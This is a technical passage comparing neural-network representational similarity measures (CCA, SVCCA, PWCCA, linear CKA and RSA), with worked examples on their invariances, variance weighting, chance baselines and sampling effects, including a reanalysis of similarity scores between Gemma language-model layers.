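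Rescaling can have little effect on SVCCA scores when the networks are trained and the cut-off is high. Raghu and colleagues compared batch-normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the activations, with the layers just before them. CCA would count each pair as identical. SVCCA gave them nearly perfect scores, and Raghu and colleagues attribute the small shortfall to a change in the directions that made up 99% of the variance.

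Raghu and colleagues give another reason for the singular value decomposition. Suppose a layer with 50 dimensions matches 50 of the 200 dimensions in each of two larger layers. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one larger layer and useful in the other. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations in both comparisons, so it can't distinguish the larger layers. If the noise is weak, the decomposition reveals the difference by keeping about 50 directions in one and 200 in the other. But the SVCCA score divides by the size of the smaller layer when averaging the correlations, so both comparisons still score 1. A narrow layer gets a perfect score with any wider layer that contains it, whatever else the wider layer represents.

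### PWCCA weights the correlations

Morcos and colleagues wanted to avoid treating all canonical correlations as equally important. They compared a layer at many points in training with its final state, and found that many of the correlations were still changing after the network's performance had stopped improving. They then compared the layer at an early point and at the midpoint of training to pick out the 100 directions that had changed least and the 100 that had changed most. The first group remained stable for the rest of training, while the second quickly became uncorrelated with the layer. They concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise, and that a plain mean of the correlations typically underestimates similarity by including them.

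Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), replaces the plain mean with the weighted mean Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. The weight αᵢ is Σⱼ|⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, where xⱼ is X's column for unit j. The vector hᵢ is the weighted sum of X's units that gives the i-th canonical correlation, scaled to length 1. Directions that account for more of the layer's activations therefore get more weight. Morcos and colleagues combined both kinds of correction in at least one experiment by removing low-variance directions before computing PWCCA.

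In a test on artificial data with known numbers of shared and unshared dimensions, the plain mean of the canonical correlations fell sharply as the unshared part grew, SVCCA fell somewhat less, and PWCCA changed little. This supports PWCCA's weighting if the unshared dimensions are noise, as they were in the test. In trained networks, a direction found in only one network may be something that only that network has learned, and giving it a low weight then hides a real difference.

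A third layer, C, shows how the weights work. It maps a, b, c and d to (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its first unit correlates perfectly with the first unit of layer A, and its second unit is uncorrelated with both units of A. The canonical correlations between A and C are therefore 1 and 0, and both CCA summaries give 0.5. The matching direction has a weight of 3 in A and the other has a weight of 1, so PWCCA gives (3 × 1 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.75. If the weights come from C, whose units have equal lengths, the score is 0.5. Because PWCCA is asymmetric, researchers have to choose which layer supplies the weights or average the two scores.

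Comparing B with C shows that PWCCA is sensitive to stretching. B is a stretched copy of A, so the canonical correlations are again 1 and 0, but the weights from B are 1 and 3, which lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.25. This contradicts *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which describes PWCCA as invariant to every invertible linear map. The invariance holds only for changes to the layer that does not supply the weights. Comparing A with B does not reveal this sensitivity, because both correlations are 1 and any weighted average of them is also 1.

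Rotating the layer that supplies the weights can also change the score, because the weights use absolute values. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum of the absolute values from 1 to 1.41 but leaves the sum of the squares at 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the canonical correlations turns PWCCA into the R² of a linear regression, which rotation does not change. For A and C, this R² is 9/10, the share of A's variance that the regression predicts from C.

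The following table, based on the one in Kornblith and colleagues, shows which changes to either layer leave the score the same in general:

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Multiplying all units by one positive number | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean or mean square | same | same | same |
| SVCCA, mean or mean square | same | same | same only if the kept subspace does not change |
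| PWCCA | changes | same | changes |

All three measures centre the activations first, so adding a constant to a unit never matters.

An experiment by Kornblith and colleagues with Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, tests the last column. They trained ten translation models from different random starts and used each measure to match corresponding layers across models, with activations from just before and just after a step that multiplies each unit by its own factor. Matching accuracy with the mean CCA score was 85.3% both before and after the step, as the invariance requires. Accuracy rose from 78.2% before the step to 83.0% after it with SVCCA, and from 88.5% to 88.9% with PWCCA.

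### When a layer has as many units as there are inputs

Ignoring all invertible linear maps creates a problem for wide layers. Kornblith and colleagues show this in Theorem 1 for two activation matrices X and Y that each have n rows, p columns and rank n. Rank n means n linearly independent columns, so p must be at least n. If a measure s stays the same when an invertible linear map is applied to its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every third matrix Z. The measure therefore cannot distinguish X from Y.

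The proof constructs an invertible linear map from X to Y. Because X has n linearly independent rows, we can add p − n rows to make a square, invertible matrix X′. Doing the same to Y gives Y′. The matrix M = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and satisfies X′M = Y′, so the first n rows give XM = Y. By assumption, applying an invertible linear map doesn't change the measure, so it cannot distinguish X from Y.

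A layer with enough independent units can produce any pattern of responses to the n inputs as a weighted sum of its units' activations. Replacing a trained layer's activations with random numbers would almost certainly leave the rank at n, so the score would not change. Setting Z = Y gives s(X, Y) = s(Y, Y), so the trained layer and the random numbers count as identical.

Centring lowers the threshold by one because the entries of each centred column add up to zero. With four inputs, the centred columns lie in a three-dimensional space. Any two layers with three independent centred columns both span this space, so they get a perfect CCA score. Two-unit layers such as A and C give planes through the origin of this space, and two such planes always share a line, so a canonical correlation of 1 was inevitable. Even with more inputs than units, unrelated layers can score well above zero, though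 this effect shrinks as inputs are added.

The theorem also shows a gap in the argument for linear invariance. That argument requires a linear map that the next layer could undo for every input the network might receive. With n inputs and at least n independent units, a linear map from one layer to the other always exists for those inputs, but it will usually fail on a new input.

SVCCA and PWCCA lack full linear invariance, so the theorem does not formally apply to them. But if both layers span the whole space, every canonical correlation is 1, so PWCCA's weighted average is also 1. SVCCA avoids this problem only if it keeps far fewer directions than there are inputs. Measures that are invariant to rotation but not to stretching, such as RSA with Euclidean distance, can still distinguish wide layers.

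Image networks reach this limit easily. A layer that outputs 96 grids of 32 by 32 numbers has 98,304 units, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that measuring similarity could require more examples than training did. Morcos and colleagues reduced the number of columns by averaging each grid into a single number. To compare the same layer in two networks, Raghu and colleagues instead treat every position in the grid as a separate input, which leaves 96 columns and gives 1,024 rows per image. In language models, each token (a word or part of a word) can also have its own row. In the translation experiment, 3,000 sentences provided 75,804 rows.

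## Why does stretching a layer lower RSA but leave a subspace score unchanged?

In the four-point example, layer B is a stretched copy of layer A. CCA gives the pair a perfect score of 1, but RSA gives −0.38. A measure called linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) helps explain the difference, because researchers can compute it either from the distances between inputs, as in RSA, or from the directions in which each layer varies, as in CCA.

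### Linear CKA and its link to RSA

To compute linear CKA, researchers centre both activation matrices and multiply each by its own transpose. This gives the tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between pairs of rows. An entry is positive if two inputs lie in roughly the same direction from the centre of the cloud, and negative if they lie in opposite directions. The score is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

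CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖‖L‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries.

The centred rows of layer A are (−1.5, −0.5), (1.5, −0.5), (−1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5). The dot products of input a with a, b, c and d are 2.5, −2, 2 and −2.5. In layer B they are 2.5, 2, −2 and −2.5. The products of matching entries add up to 4.5 in each of the four rows, so ⟨K, L⟩ is 18. The squared entries of each table add up to 82. Linear CKA is 18/82, or about 0.22.

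The CKA formula is older than its use on neural networks. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) defines it for comparing kernels, which are functions that measure how alike two data points are. An earlier definition left out the centring, and its scores did not correlate well with the kernels' accuracy. Gröger and colleagues note that, on centred data, linear CKA equals what statisticians call the RV coefficient.

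RSA and CKA usually give different scores. The workshop paper *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) showed that they are largely the same once RSA includes a centring step. If we centre RDMs of squared Euclidean distances and compare them by cosine similarity, the RSA score equals linear CKA.

The proof needs only a little algebra. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

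Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Let k be the column of diagonal entries Kᵢᵢ and 1 a column of n ones. Then the whole RDM is D = k1ᵀ + 1kᵀ − 2K. Centring a table means multiplying it on both sides by H = I − 11ᵀ/n, which subtracts each entry's row mean and column mean and adds back the overall mean. Because H1 = 0, the first two terms disappear, leaving

HDH = −2HKH

The same holds for the other layer. Multiplying both tables by −2 does not change the cosine between them, so comparing the centred RDMs gives the same score as comparing the centred dot-product tables.

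We can check this on the four points. The squared distances from point a in layer A are 0, 9, 1 and 10. Every row and column has a mean of 5, so centring subtracts 5 and gives −5, 4, −4 and 5. These are −2 times the dot products, which are 2.5, −2, 2 and −2.5.

The comparison now includes the diagonal, which RSA normally leaves out. Centring changes each diagonal entry from zero to −2 times that input's squared distance from the centre of the cloud, and these distances can differ between layers.

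Similar results had appeared before. Williams points to a 2013 paper on statistical tests that contains essentially the same mathematics. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) reached linear CKA by a different route, using a whitened comparison to correct for correlated errors in the distances. Each squared distance is a weighted sum of entries of K, and distances that share an input also share some of those entries. Correcting for this overlap turns the comparison of distances back into a comparison of dot products.

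The proof does not cover RSA with Spearman correlation, which Williams sets aside as hard to analyse. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) explains that RSA in its original form takes the Spearman correlation between the entries above the diagonal, while CKA uses the sizes of all the entries. A published RSA score based on ranks therefore does not measure the same thing as a CKA score, though the two may be close.

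The result extends to some nonlinear versions of CKA. A common one replaces the dot product with exp(−‖x − x′‖²/ℓ), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The matching "distance" is 2 minus twice this number. It grows with the ordinary distance until it levels off at a point that depends on ℓ, so differences among distant pairs hardly matter. Kornblith and colleagues found that this version and the linear one gave similar results in most of their experiments.

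### What centring does to the score

Without centring, the cosine score on squared distances for the four points is 236/364, or about 0.65. Centring lowers it to 0.22, and Pearson correlation over the six distances gives −0.32. The scores differ because the methods weight the average distance differently.

The squared distances in both layers have a mean of 40/6. The mean contributes 266.7 to the sum of products between the two lists, and the deviations from the mean contribute −30.7. In the sum of squares for either list, the mean again contributes 266.7 and the deviations contribute 97.3. The three scores are then:

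| Score | Weight on the mean distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, uncentred | 1 | (266.7 − 30.7)/(266.7 + 97.3) | 0.65 |
| Linear CKA | 1/4 | (66.7 − 30.7)/(66.7 + 97.3) | 0.22 |
| Pearson | 0 | −30.7/97.3 | −0.32 |

The quarter comes from the number of inputs. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that, when noise affects all inputs equally, the average of all the distances varies n times as much as most other patterns in the RDM. With 40 inputs, for example, it varies 40 times as much. Whitening divides each pattern by its variance, so the average counts for less. (With inputs at unequal distances from the centre, a third group of patterns comes in, with half the variance of the average, and the calculation is less tidy.)

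An uncentred cosine score can be well above zero even for unrelated layers. Suppose two layers have one unit each. On three inputs, the first layer's activations are 1, −1 and 0, and the second layer's are 1, 1 and −2. The units are uncorrelated, so CCA and CKA are both 0. The squared distances between inputs are 4, 1 and 1 in the first layer and 0, 9 and 9 in the second, and their cosine similarity is 18/54, or 1/3. Williams reports that no arrangement of three points in a plane can give an uncentred score below 1/3. The Pearson correlation between the same distances is −1, because the pair of inputs furthest apart in the first layer is closest in the second.

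Unlike a Pearson RSA score, CKA cannot be negative, because ⟨K, L⟩ equals the sum of the squared dot products between the columns of X and the columns of Y. A CKA score of 0.2 and a Pearson RSA score of 0.2 are therefore on different scales. Williams considers it an open question whether researchers should generally centre their RDMs.

### Variance as a weight

The link to CCA comes from the same sum of squares. A centred activation matrix has principal components, which are uncorrelated columns of length 1 ordered by how much of the layer's variation they account for. Let the components of X be u₁, u₂ and so on, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and let those of Y be v₁, v₂ and so on, with variances μ₁, μ₂ and so on. (Each "variance" here is a sum of squares over the inputs, but the difference cancels.) Kornblith and colleagues write the mean squared canonical correlation and linear CKA in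 these terms:

R²(CCA) = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²)

CCA and CKA both add up the squared correlations between every principal component of one layer and every principal component of the other. CCA weights them equally, while CKA multiplies each by the variances of its two components, so two layers get a high CKA score only if they share directions that have high variance in both.

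Layers A and B have the same two components, with variances 9 and 1 in A, and 1 and 9 in B. The squared correlation is 1 for each matching pair and 0 otherwise, so R² for CCA is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. CKA is (9 × 1 + 1 × 9)/82 = 18/82, or about 0.22. Stretching the layer changed only the variances, which affect CKA but not CCA. Stretching it in some other direction would also change the components, but they would still span the same subspace, and the CCA sum depends only on the subspace.

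Suppose a larger layer has ten uncorrelated units with equal variance, and we compare it with a copy in which one unit is stretched. CCA gives 1 however far we stretch the unit, but CKA falls. Doubling the unit's activations multiplies its variance by 4 and lowers CKA from 1 to 0.82. Multiplying them by ten lowers CKA to 0.34. With more stretching, CKA approaches 1/√10, or about 0.32, but stays above it, because the stretched unit comes to account for nearly all of the copy's variance but only a tenth of the original's. With 100 units, the limit would be 0.1.

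Weighting by variance can also raise the score. Suppose each of two layers has ten uncorrelated units, one with a variance of 100 and nine with a variance of 1. If the layers share only the high-variance unit and their other units are uncorrelated across layers, one canonical correlation is 1 and the other nine are 0, so the mean is 0.1. CKA is 100²/(100² + 9), or about 0.999. If the layers share only the nine low-variance units, the mean canonical correlation is 0.9 and CKA is 9/(100² + 9), or about 0.001.

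In a third case, the layers share all ten directions but the large direction in one layer is a small direction in the other. CCA is then 1 and CKA is 0.02. The table adds some other measures for comparison:

| Measure | Share only the large direction | Share only the nine small ones | Share all ten, but a different one is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
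| Regression R² | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Normalised Bures similarity | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| SVCCA with a 90% cut-off | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

CKA gives large directions more weight than the other weighted measures do. If a direction has the same variance in both layers, its weight in CKA is the variance squared, so the large direction here counts 10,000 times as much as a small one. It counts 100 times as much in normalised Bures similarity, which adds up the singular values of XᵀY instead of their squares, and ten times as much in PWCCA. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) tested this by disturbing one principal component of a set of brain recordings at a time. The effect on CKA grew with the square of the component's variance, while the effect on normalised Bures similarity grew in proportion to the variance.

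The SVCCA row depends heavily on the cut-off. At 90%, SVCCA keeps only the large direction in each layer. The usual 99% cut-off would keep nine of the ten directions, so the first two scores would be much closer to the CCA scores.

An RSA score can therefore be either lower or higher than a subspace score on the same layers, depending on which directions the layers share. Kornblith and colleagues examined the shared directions in two CIFAR-10 networks with the same design but different random starts. They multiplied each principal component of one network's layer by the other network's dot-product table. If a component is also principal in the second network, this changes its length but not its direction. The two networks' tables had similar effects on the largest components, but these were far fewer than the layer's dimensions. In the last layer before the output step, which had 64 units,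 there were about 10 such components, the same as the number of image classes.

These networks are closest to the first column of the table. For such a pair, variance weighting should make CKA higher than CCA, so it would not explain why RSA is low when a subspace score is high. The case in the third column could explain this, and it seems more likely for networks that differ in design or training, since there is then no particular reason for the same directions to have high variance in both. However, Kornblith and colleagues' result is for a small image network and may not hold for language models.

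### Why distances square the correlations

Even if every direction has the same variance, RSA tends to give a lower score than the mean canonical correlation. CCA correlates signed positions along a direction. RSA uses distances, which lose the sign, and this squares the correlation and so lowers the score.

In the simplest case, each layer has one unit. Suppose two inputs differ by u in the first layer and by v in the second, where u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The squared distances u² and v² then each have mean 1 and variance 2. By a standard result, the mean of u²v² is 1 + 2ρ², so the covariance of the squared distances is (1 + 2ρ²) − 1 = 2ρ² and their correlation is 2ρ²/2 = ρ².

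The same calculation works for whole layers. Let Σ_X and Σ_Y be the covariance matrices of the two layers' units, and Σ_XY the matrix of covariances between units of one layer and units of the other. The difference between two independently drawn inputs has twice these covariances. For jointly Gaussian activations, the covariance between the squares of two such differences is twice their squared covariance. Adding this up over all pairs of units gives 8‖Σ_XY‖² for the covariance between the layers' squared distances, and 8‖Σ_X‖² and 8‖Σ_Y‖² for their variances. The correlation is

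‖Σ_XY‖² / (‖Σ_X‖‖Σ_Y‖)

This is linear CKA for the whole population of inputs rather than a sample. So if the activations are Gaussian, ordinary RSA with Pearson correlation and squared Euclidean distances approaches linear CKA as the number of inputs grows, even when the RDMs are not centred. The four-point example has too few inputs for this to apply, which is why its scores of −0.32 and 0.22 are far apart.

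If both layers have p units and all directions within a layer have equal variance, the RSA formula reduces to the mean squared canonical correlation. If every canonical correlation is 0.7, for example, the mean CCA score is 0.7 and the RSA score is 0.49. The scores differ only because RSA averages the squared correlations, while mean CCA averages the correlations themselves.

Plain distances give a similar result to squared ones. In one dimension, with ρ = 0.7, the correlation between the absolute differences |u| and |v| is about 0.45, slightly lower than the 0.49 for squared differences. Spearman correlation also gives a similar result. With many equal directions, the squared distances roughly follow a bell curve, so a Pearson correlation of 0.49 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.47. The rank-based scores that Williams's proof leaves out are therefore close to CKA in this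 idealised case.

Activations in real networks are often not Gaussian. For centred activations x and y of any distribution, the covariance between the squared distances is

4‖Σ_XY‖² + 2 cov(‖x‖², ‖y‖²)

The second term measures whether inputs that lie far from the centre in one layer also lie far from it in the other. With Gaussian activations it equals the first term, so the total is 8‖Σ_XY‖². If a few inputs are extreme in both layers, the second term can dominate, and the Pearson score then depends mostly on those inputs. If all inputs are equally far from the centre, the second term is zero.

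For one pair of language models, the mean canonical correlation was 0.70 and CKA was 0.195. Squaring the correlations explains only part of this difference, because a mean of 0.70 implies a mean square of at least 0.49. Unequal variances could explain the rest. For example, if all the correlations are 0.7 and one of ten otherwise equal directions is stretched a little under sixfold in one of the layers, CKA is about 0.195. The two scores are therefore compatible with layers that match moderately well in every direction. Other combinations of variances and correlations would give the same two scores, so the scores alone are not enough to identify the right one.

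### Should variance count?

Kornblith and colleagues think the size of a direction matters to the network, in which case RSA's sensitivity to stretching is not a fault. They point out that a measure that ignores size gives the same score whether two networks match only in their large components or only in their small ones. Their argument also relies on the sizes being consistent between training runs.

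Their Transformer experiment is further evidence of this consistency. Linear CKA, unlike CCA, changes when the translation models multiply each unit by its own factor just before an attention or feed-forward step. CKA measured just after the multiplication shows a checkerboard pattern across networks, in which blocks of the same type resemble one another more than they resemble blocks of the other type. CKA also matched corresponding layers correctly 95.6% of the time after the multiplication and 78.6% of the time before it.

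This is fairly strong evidence that the scales contain information. They were consistent across networks even though the weight matrix in the next step could have compensated for different scales. But that consistency could be a side effect of how training adjusts a given architecture, which would not make the scales important for what the network computes.

The opposing argument is that a later layer can rescale whatever it receives. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make this argument more exact for pairs of networks that solve a hard task with no spare units. They prove that if two such networks match up to a linear map (plus a constant) at two successive layers, the individual units at the earlier layer also match. With ReLU, each unit matches its partner only up to a scaling factor, but with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, that factor has to be 1.

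Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, which the next layer's weights can cancel. Softplus bends gradually, so multiplying its input changes the shape of its response. A ReLU network can therefore still compute the same function after a layer is stretched along individual units, but a softplus network generally can't.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of measure matters less when the task is hard. Their theorems concern minimal networks, but trained networks usually have more units than they need, so the one-to-one matching between units may not occur in practice. With or without that matching, linear CKA can differ from other measures, because two layers that match exactly up to a linear map may scale their units differently. Layers A and B match in this way but have different scales, and their CKA score is only 0.22.

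Irrelevant activity can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers a representation with k dimensions and a copy with strong random noise added. As the noise grows, the copy's dot-product table approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, in which every input is equally unlike every other. CKA then falls to at most about √(k/n), where n is the number of inputs, or about 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. If the noise lies along directions that the next layer ignores, both representations have the same effect on that layer despite the low score.

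Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, offer a way to make the disagreement more precise. Suppose something downstream of a layer tries to reproduce a target z, a list of n numbers with one for each input, from a weighted sum Xw of the layer's units. It chooses the weights w to maximise

zᵀXw/n − ½wᵀGw

The first term increases with the agreement between the output Xw and the target. The second term penalises the size of the weights if G is the identity matrix, or the size of the output if G is the layer's covariance matrix. Harvey and colleagues fit the best weights for each of two layers, then average the agreement between the two outputs over random targets. After normalisation, a penalty on the weights gives linear CKA, and a penalty on the output gives the mean squared canonical correlation (for layers of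 equal width).

In the four-point example, let the target be the first principal component, (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). With a penalty on the output, both layers reproduce it exactly. With a penalty on the weights, layer A returns the target multiplied by 2.25 and layer B returns it multiplied by 0.25, because B would need large weights to amplify its weak first unit. For the second component, the two multipliers swap. When the target mixes the two components, A's output mostly follows the first and B's mostly follows the second, so the outputs agree poorly.

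The dispute then depends on whether large weights are a disadvantage. If they aren't, a weak direction is as useful as a strong one, and there is little reason to prefer CKA. In practice they often are, because many training procedures penalise large weights, and large weights amplify any noise in the units. This favours counting high-variance directions somewhat more, though not necessarily as steeply as CKA does. The argument also assumes that all targets are equally likely. A real network computes particular things, and if one of them depends on a weak direction, CKA will understate that direction's importance.

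Researchers can also use a measure between CCA and linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues describe one called canonical ridge, a version of CCA that gives each component a weight of λ/(λ + κ), where λ is the component's variance and κ is a number the researcher sets. With κ = 0, all components count equally and the score is the mean squared canonical correlation. As κ grows, the weights become proportional to the variances and the normalised score approaches linear CKA. In the first two ten-direction cases, κ = 10 gives scores of 0.92 and 0.08, between those of CCA and CKA. Kornblith and colleagues do not recommend canonical ridge for exploratory work, because choosing κ by testing it on held-out data is slow and the meaning of "similarity" then depends on the chosen value.

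## How much of the gap comes from sample size and different baselines?

Stretching, variance weighting and squaring would make RSA and subspace scores differ even with unlimited inputs and perfect measurements. Actual comparisons use a limited set of inputs, which affects the two kinds of score differently, so part of a gap between them can come from the measurement instead of the layers.

### What unrelated layers score

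CCA finds the weighted sums of units that correlate best. With few inputs, some weighted sums of unrelated units correlate by chance, and CCA selects them. We can calculate the average value this produces for the mean squared canonical correlation, which Kornblith and colleagues write as ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖²/p₁. Here Q_X and Q_Y are the orthonormal bases of the two column spaces, and p₁ is the width of the narrower layer.

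Each column of Q_X has length 1 and, because of centring, lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The units of Y span p₂ of those dimensions. If the layers are unrelated, the column has no preferred direction relative to Y's subspace, so on average a share p₂/(n − 1) of its squared length lies inside it. The formula adds up these shares over the p₁ columns and divides by p₁, so the average score is

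p₂/(n − 1)

For two layers of equal width p, the chance level is p/(n − 1). Even if the activations aren't Gaussian, the average over all ways of shuffling the rows of Y is exactly p₂/(n − 1), provided that neither layer has redundant units. For the four points, this average is 2/3, since 8 of the 24 possible orders give a CCA score of 1 and the other 16 give 0.5.

The mean canonical correlation has a higher chance level than the mean square. For wide Gaussian layers, random matrix theory gives approximate values for both, and for the largest single correlation. With 100 units in each layer they are:

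| Inputs | Mean square | Mean | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Using ten times as many inputs divides the mean squared correlation by ten, but the mean correlation by only about three. With 200 inputs, at least one correlation must be 1, because two 100-dimensional subspaces of a 199-dimensional space always share a line. Theorem 1 describes the extreme case, in which every correlation is 1.

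RSA fits no weights, and with Pearson or Spearman correlation its average score over all shuffles of the inputs is exactly zero. Across those shuffles, every distance appears in every position of the RDM equally often. The averaged RDM therefore has the mean distance in every position, so it has no covariance with the other RDM. Individual shuffles still score somewhat above or below zero. Cosine similarity has a high baseline, as in the example with four points.

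Linear CKA also has a positive baseline, because an input's dot product with itself stays on the diagonal when the inputs are shuffled, and these diagonal entries are always large. The argument used for CCA gives an average over shuffles of √(D_X·D_Y)/(n − 1), where D = (Σλ)²/Σλ² is a layer's effective number of dimensions and the λs are the variances of its principal components. D equals the number of units if all the variances are equal and approaches 1 if one of them dominates. The four points have a baseline of 0.41, so their CKA score of 0.22 is below chance. The centred form of RSA that equals linear CKA has the same baseline.

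Gröger and colleagues measured the baselines by scoring pairs of unrelated random activation matrices, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units, on a range of similarity measures. CKA rose steadily with the ratio of units to inputs. PWCCA approached its maximum once there were about as many units as inputs. RSA stayed near zero throughout, an exception to their general argument that measures based on all pairs of inputs have a baseline that grows with width.

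Gröger and colleagues also state that CCA does not follow the units-to-inputs rule they derive for CKA. In their simulations, mean CCA peaked when the number of units (p) was about equal to the number of inputs (n), then fell. This is compatible with a chance level of p/(n − 1), which applies only up to p = n − 1, where it reaches 1. Beyond that point there are n − 1 perfect correlations, so their mean can fall only if their sum is divided by p instead of n − 1, which probably explains the decline.

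Chance explains almost none of the SVCCA score of 0.70 or the RSA score of 0.195 mentioned earlier. Both scores come from *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024), which compared a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B with a layer of Gemma-2-9B. Each row of the matrices was a feature direction learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sparse combination of many such directions. Lan and colleagues matched the features between models, then shuffled the matches ten times to get a baseline. The shuffled scores averaged 0.009 for SVCCA and 0.000438 for RSA.

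### Which components enter the average

An SVCCA score covers only the components that went into it, so a low baseline does not make it representative of the whole layer. Researchers can restrict the average by keeping only the highest-variance components of each layer before running CCA, or by running CCA on all components and averaging only the highest canonical correlations.

Keeping fewer components before running CCA lowers the chance level, because CCA then has fewer directions to combine. With 1,000 inputs, the mean squared correlation expected by chance is about 0.01 for ten components and 0.10 for 100. Averaging only the highest correlations raises the chance level, because it selects the directions that happen to match best. For unrelated layers with 100 units and 1,000 inputs, the ten highest canonical correlations average about 0.54, twice the average of all 100.

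If the layers are related, CCA can give a higher score when it keeps only the largest components or averages only the highest correlations. Suppose two layers share 100 directions, ten with a variance of 2 and the rest with a variance of 1. The ten high-variance directions correlate at 0.9 across the layers, and the others at 0.2. With plenty of inputs, CCA on all the directions gives a mean correlation of 0.27. Keeping the ten largest components or averaging the ten highest correlations gives 0.90. RSA with squared distances gives about 0.28, assuming Gaussian activations. The choice of components therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between 0.90 and 0.28. If the low-variance directions matched best, keeping only the high-variance ones would lower the score.

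There is no standard number of components to keep. The usual rule keeps 99% of the variance, but *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* always keeps ten and calls the result CCA. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of variance cut-offs on image networks trained from different random starts, and SVCCA did not recover which layers corresponded at any cut-off.

Lan and colleagues describe their SVCCA score as the mean of the top canonical correlations. Their shuffled scores suggest that very few correlations went into it. If CCA compares a single direction from each layer, it has nothing to fit, and the average size of a chance correlation over n rows is about √(2/(π(n − 1))). Lan and colleagues also scored small groups of features with related meanings in two other models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. The shuffled scores for these groups nearly match the formula:

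| Group of features | Rows | Shuffled SVCCA | Formula for one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Two directions per layer would already give about 0.08 for the largest group. The baseline of 0.009 for the Gemma models supports the same conclusion. Lan and colleagues typically kept about 20% of the feature pairs, which would be roughly 3,300 rows here. With that many rows, 100 directions per layer would have a chance mean of about 0.15.

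This evidence is indirect, but if the inference is right, the score of 0.70 describes how well one direction in the first matrix tracks one direction in the second, while the RSA score of 0.195 is based on the arrangement of all the rows. The two scores could then differ greatly even if RSA and CCA would agree if applied to the same set of directions.

### Noise and missing units

Random noise in the units lowers both kinds of score, but by different amounts. Suppose we record the same layer twice, once without noise and once with independent noise of variance σ² in every unit. Along a direction with variance λ, the correlation between the recordings is √(λ/(λ + σ²)), so noise lowers the correlation most along low-variance directions.

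If a layer has ten directions with variance 1 and the noise also has variance 1, mean CCA falls from 1 to 0.71. RSA with squared distances falls to 0.50, because it squares the correlations. But if one of the ten directions has a variance of 100, mean CCA is 0.74 and RSA is 0.99. The other nine directions make up most of the CCA average but hardly affect the distances. Noise therefore widens the gap when the variance is evenly spread and can reverse it when a few directions dominate, though artificial networks normally don't have this kind of noise.

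Recording only some of the units causes a different error, which mainly concerns neuroscience. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* models a recording as N random mixtures of a much larger population and assumes that repeated trials have already averaged out the noise. With few recorded neurons, the strong principal components of the recording are somewhat tilted from those of the population. If a component's variance is below a threshold that depends on the ratio of stimuli to neurons, it mixes with many others in the recording and has almost no overlap with the original.

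Both CCA and CKA then underestimate the similarity. CKA does so mainly because its denominator grows. On average, the random mixtures leave the agreement between the two dot-product tables unchanged, but they add spurious entries that make the recorded table larger. The CKA between a population and its own recording works out to about √(N/(N + D + 1)), where N is the number of recorded neurons and D is the effective number of dimensions defined above. For D = 50 and N = 20, this is only 0.53.

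Recording only some of a brain's neurons can change which of two models looks more like that brain. In one simulation, the first model shared the brain's three strongest components and the second shared the next three. The second model had the higher true score, but with 200 stimuli and 30 recorded neurons, the components it shared with the brain were estimated less accurately, and the first model scored higher.

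The paper proposes a correction that assumes the population's variances fall off as a power law. It estimates the rate from the recording, calculates how much each component should have blurred, and then searches for the true overlaps that would best reproduce the observed ones. When two simulated populations were identical, the corrected score was close to the true value of 1 even with about 20 neurons. The correction also raised the scores of computer models against recordings from V2, an area of the monkey visual cortex, using 20 of the 103 available neurons, but this does not test its accuracy because the true scores are unknown. The paper extends its analysis to RSA only in the centred form equivalent to CKA.

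Researchers comparing two artificial networks can avoid the problem by recording every unit. But this makes the activation matrices wider, which causes trouble when there are few inputs.

### When all the distances are nearly equal

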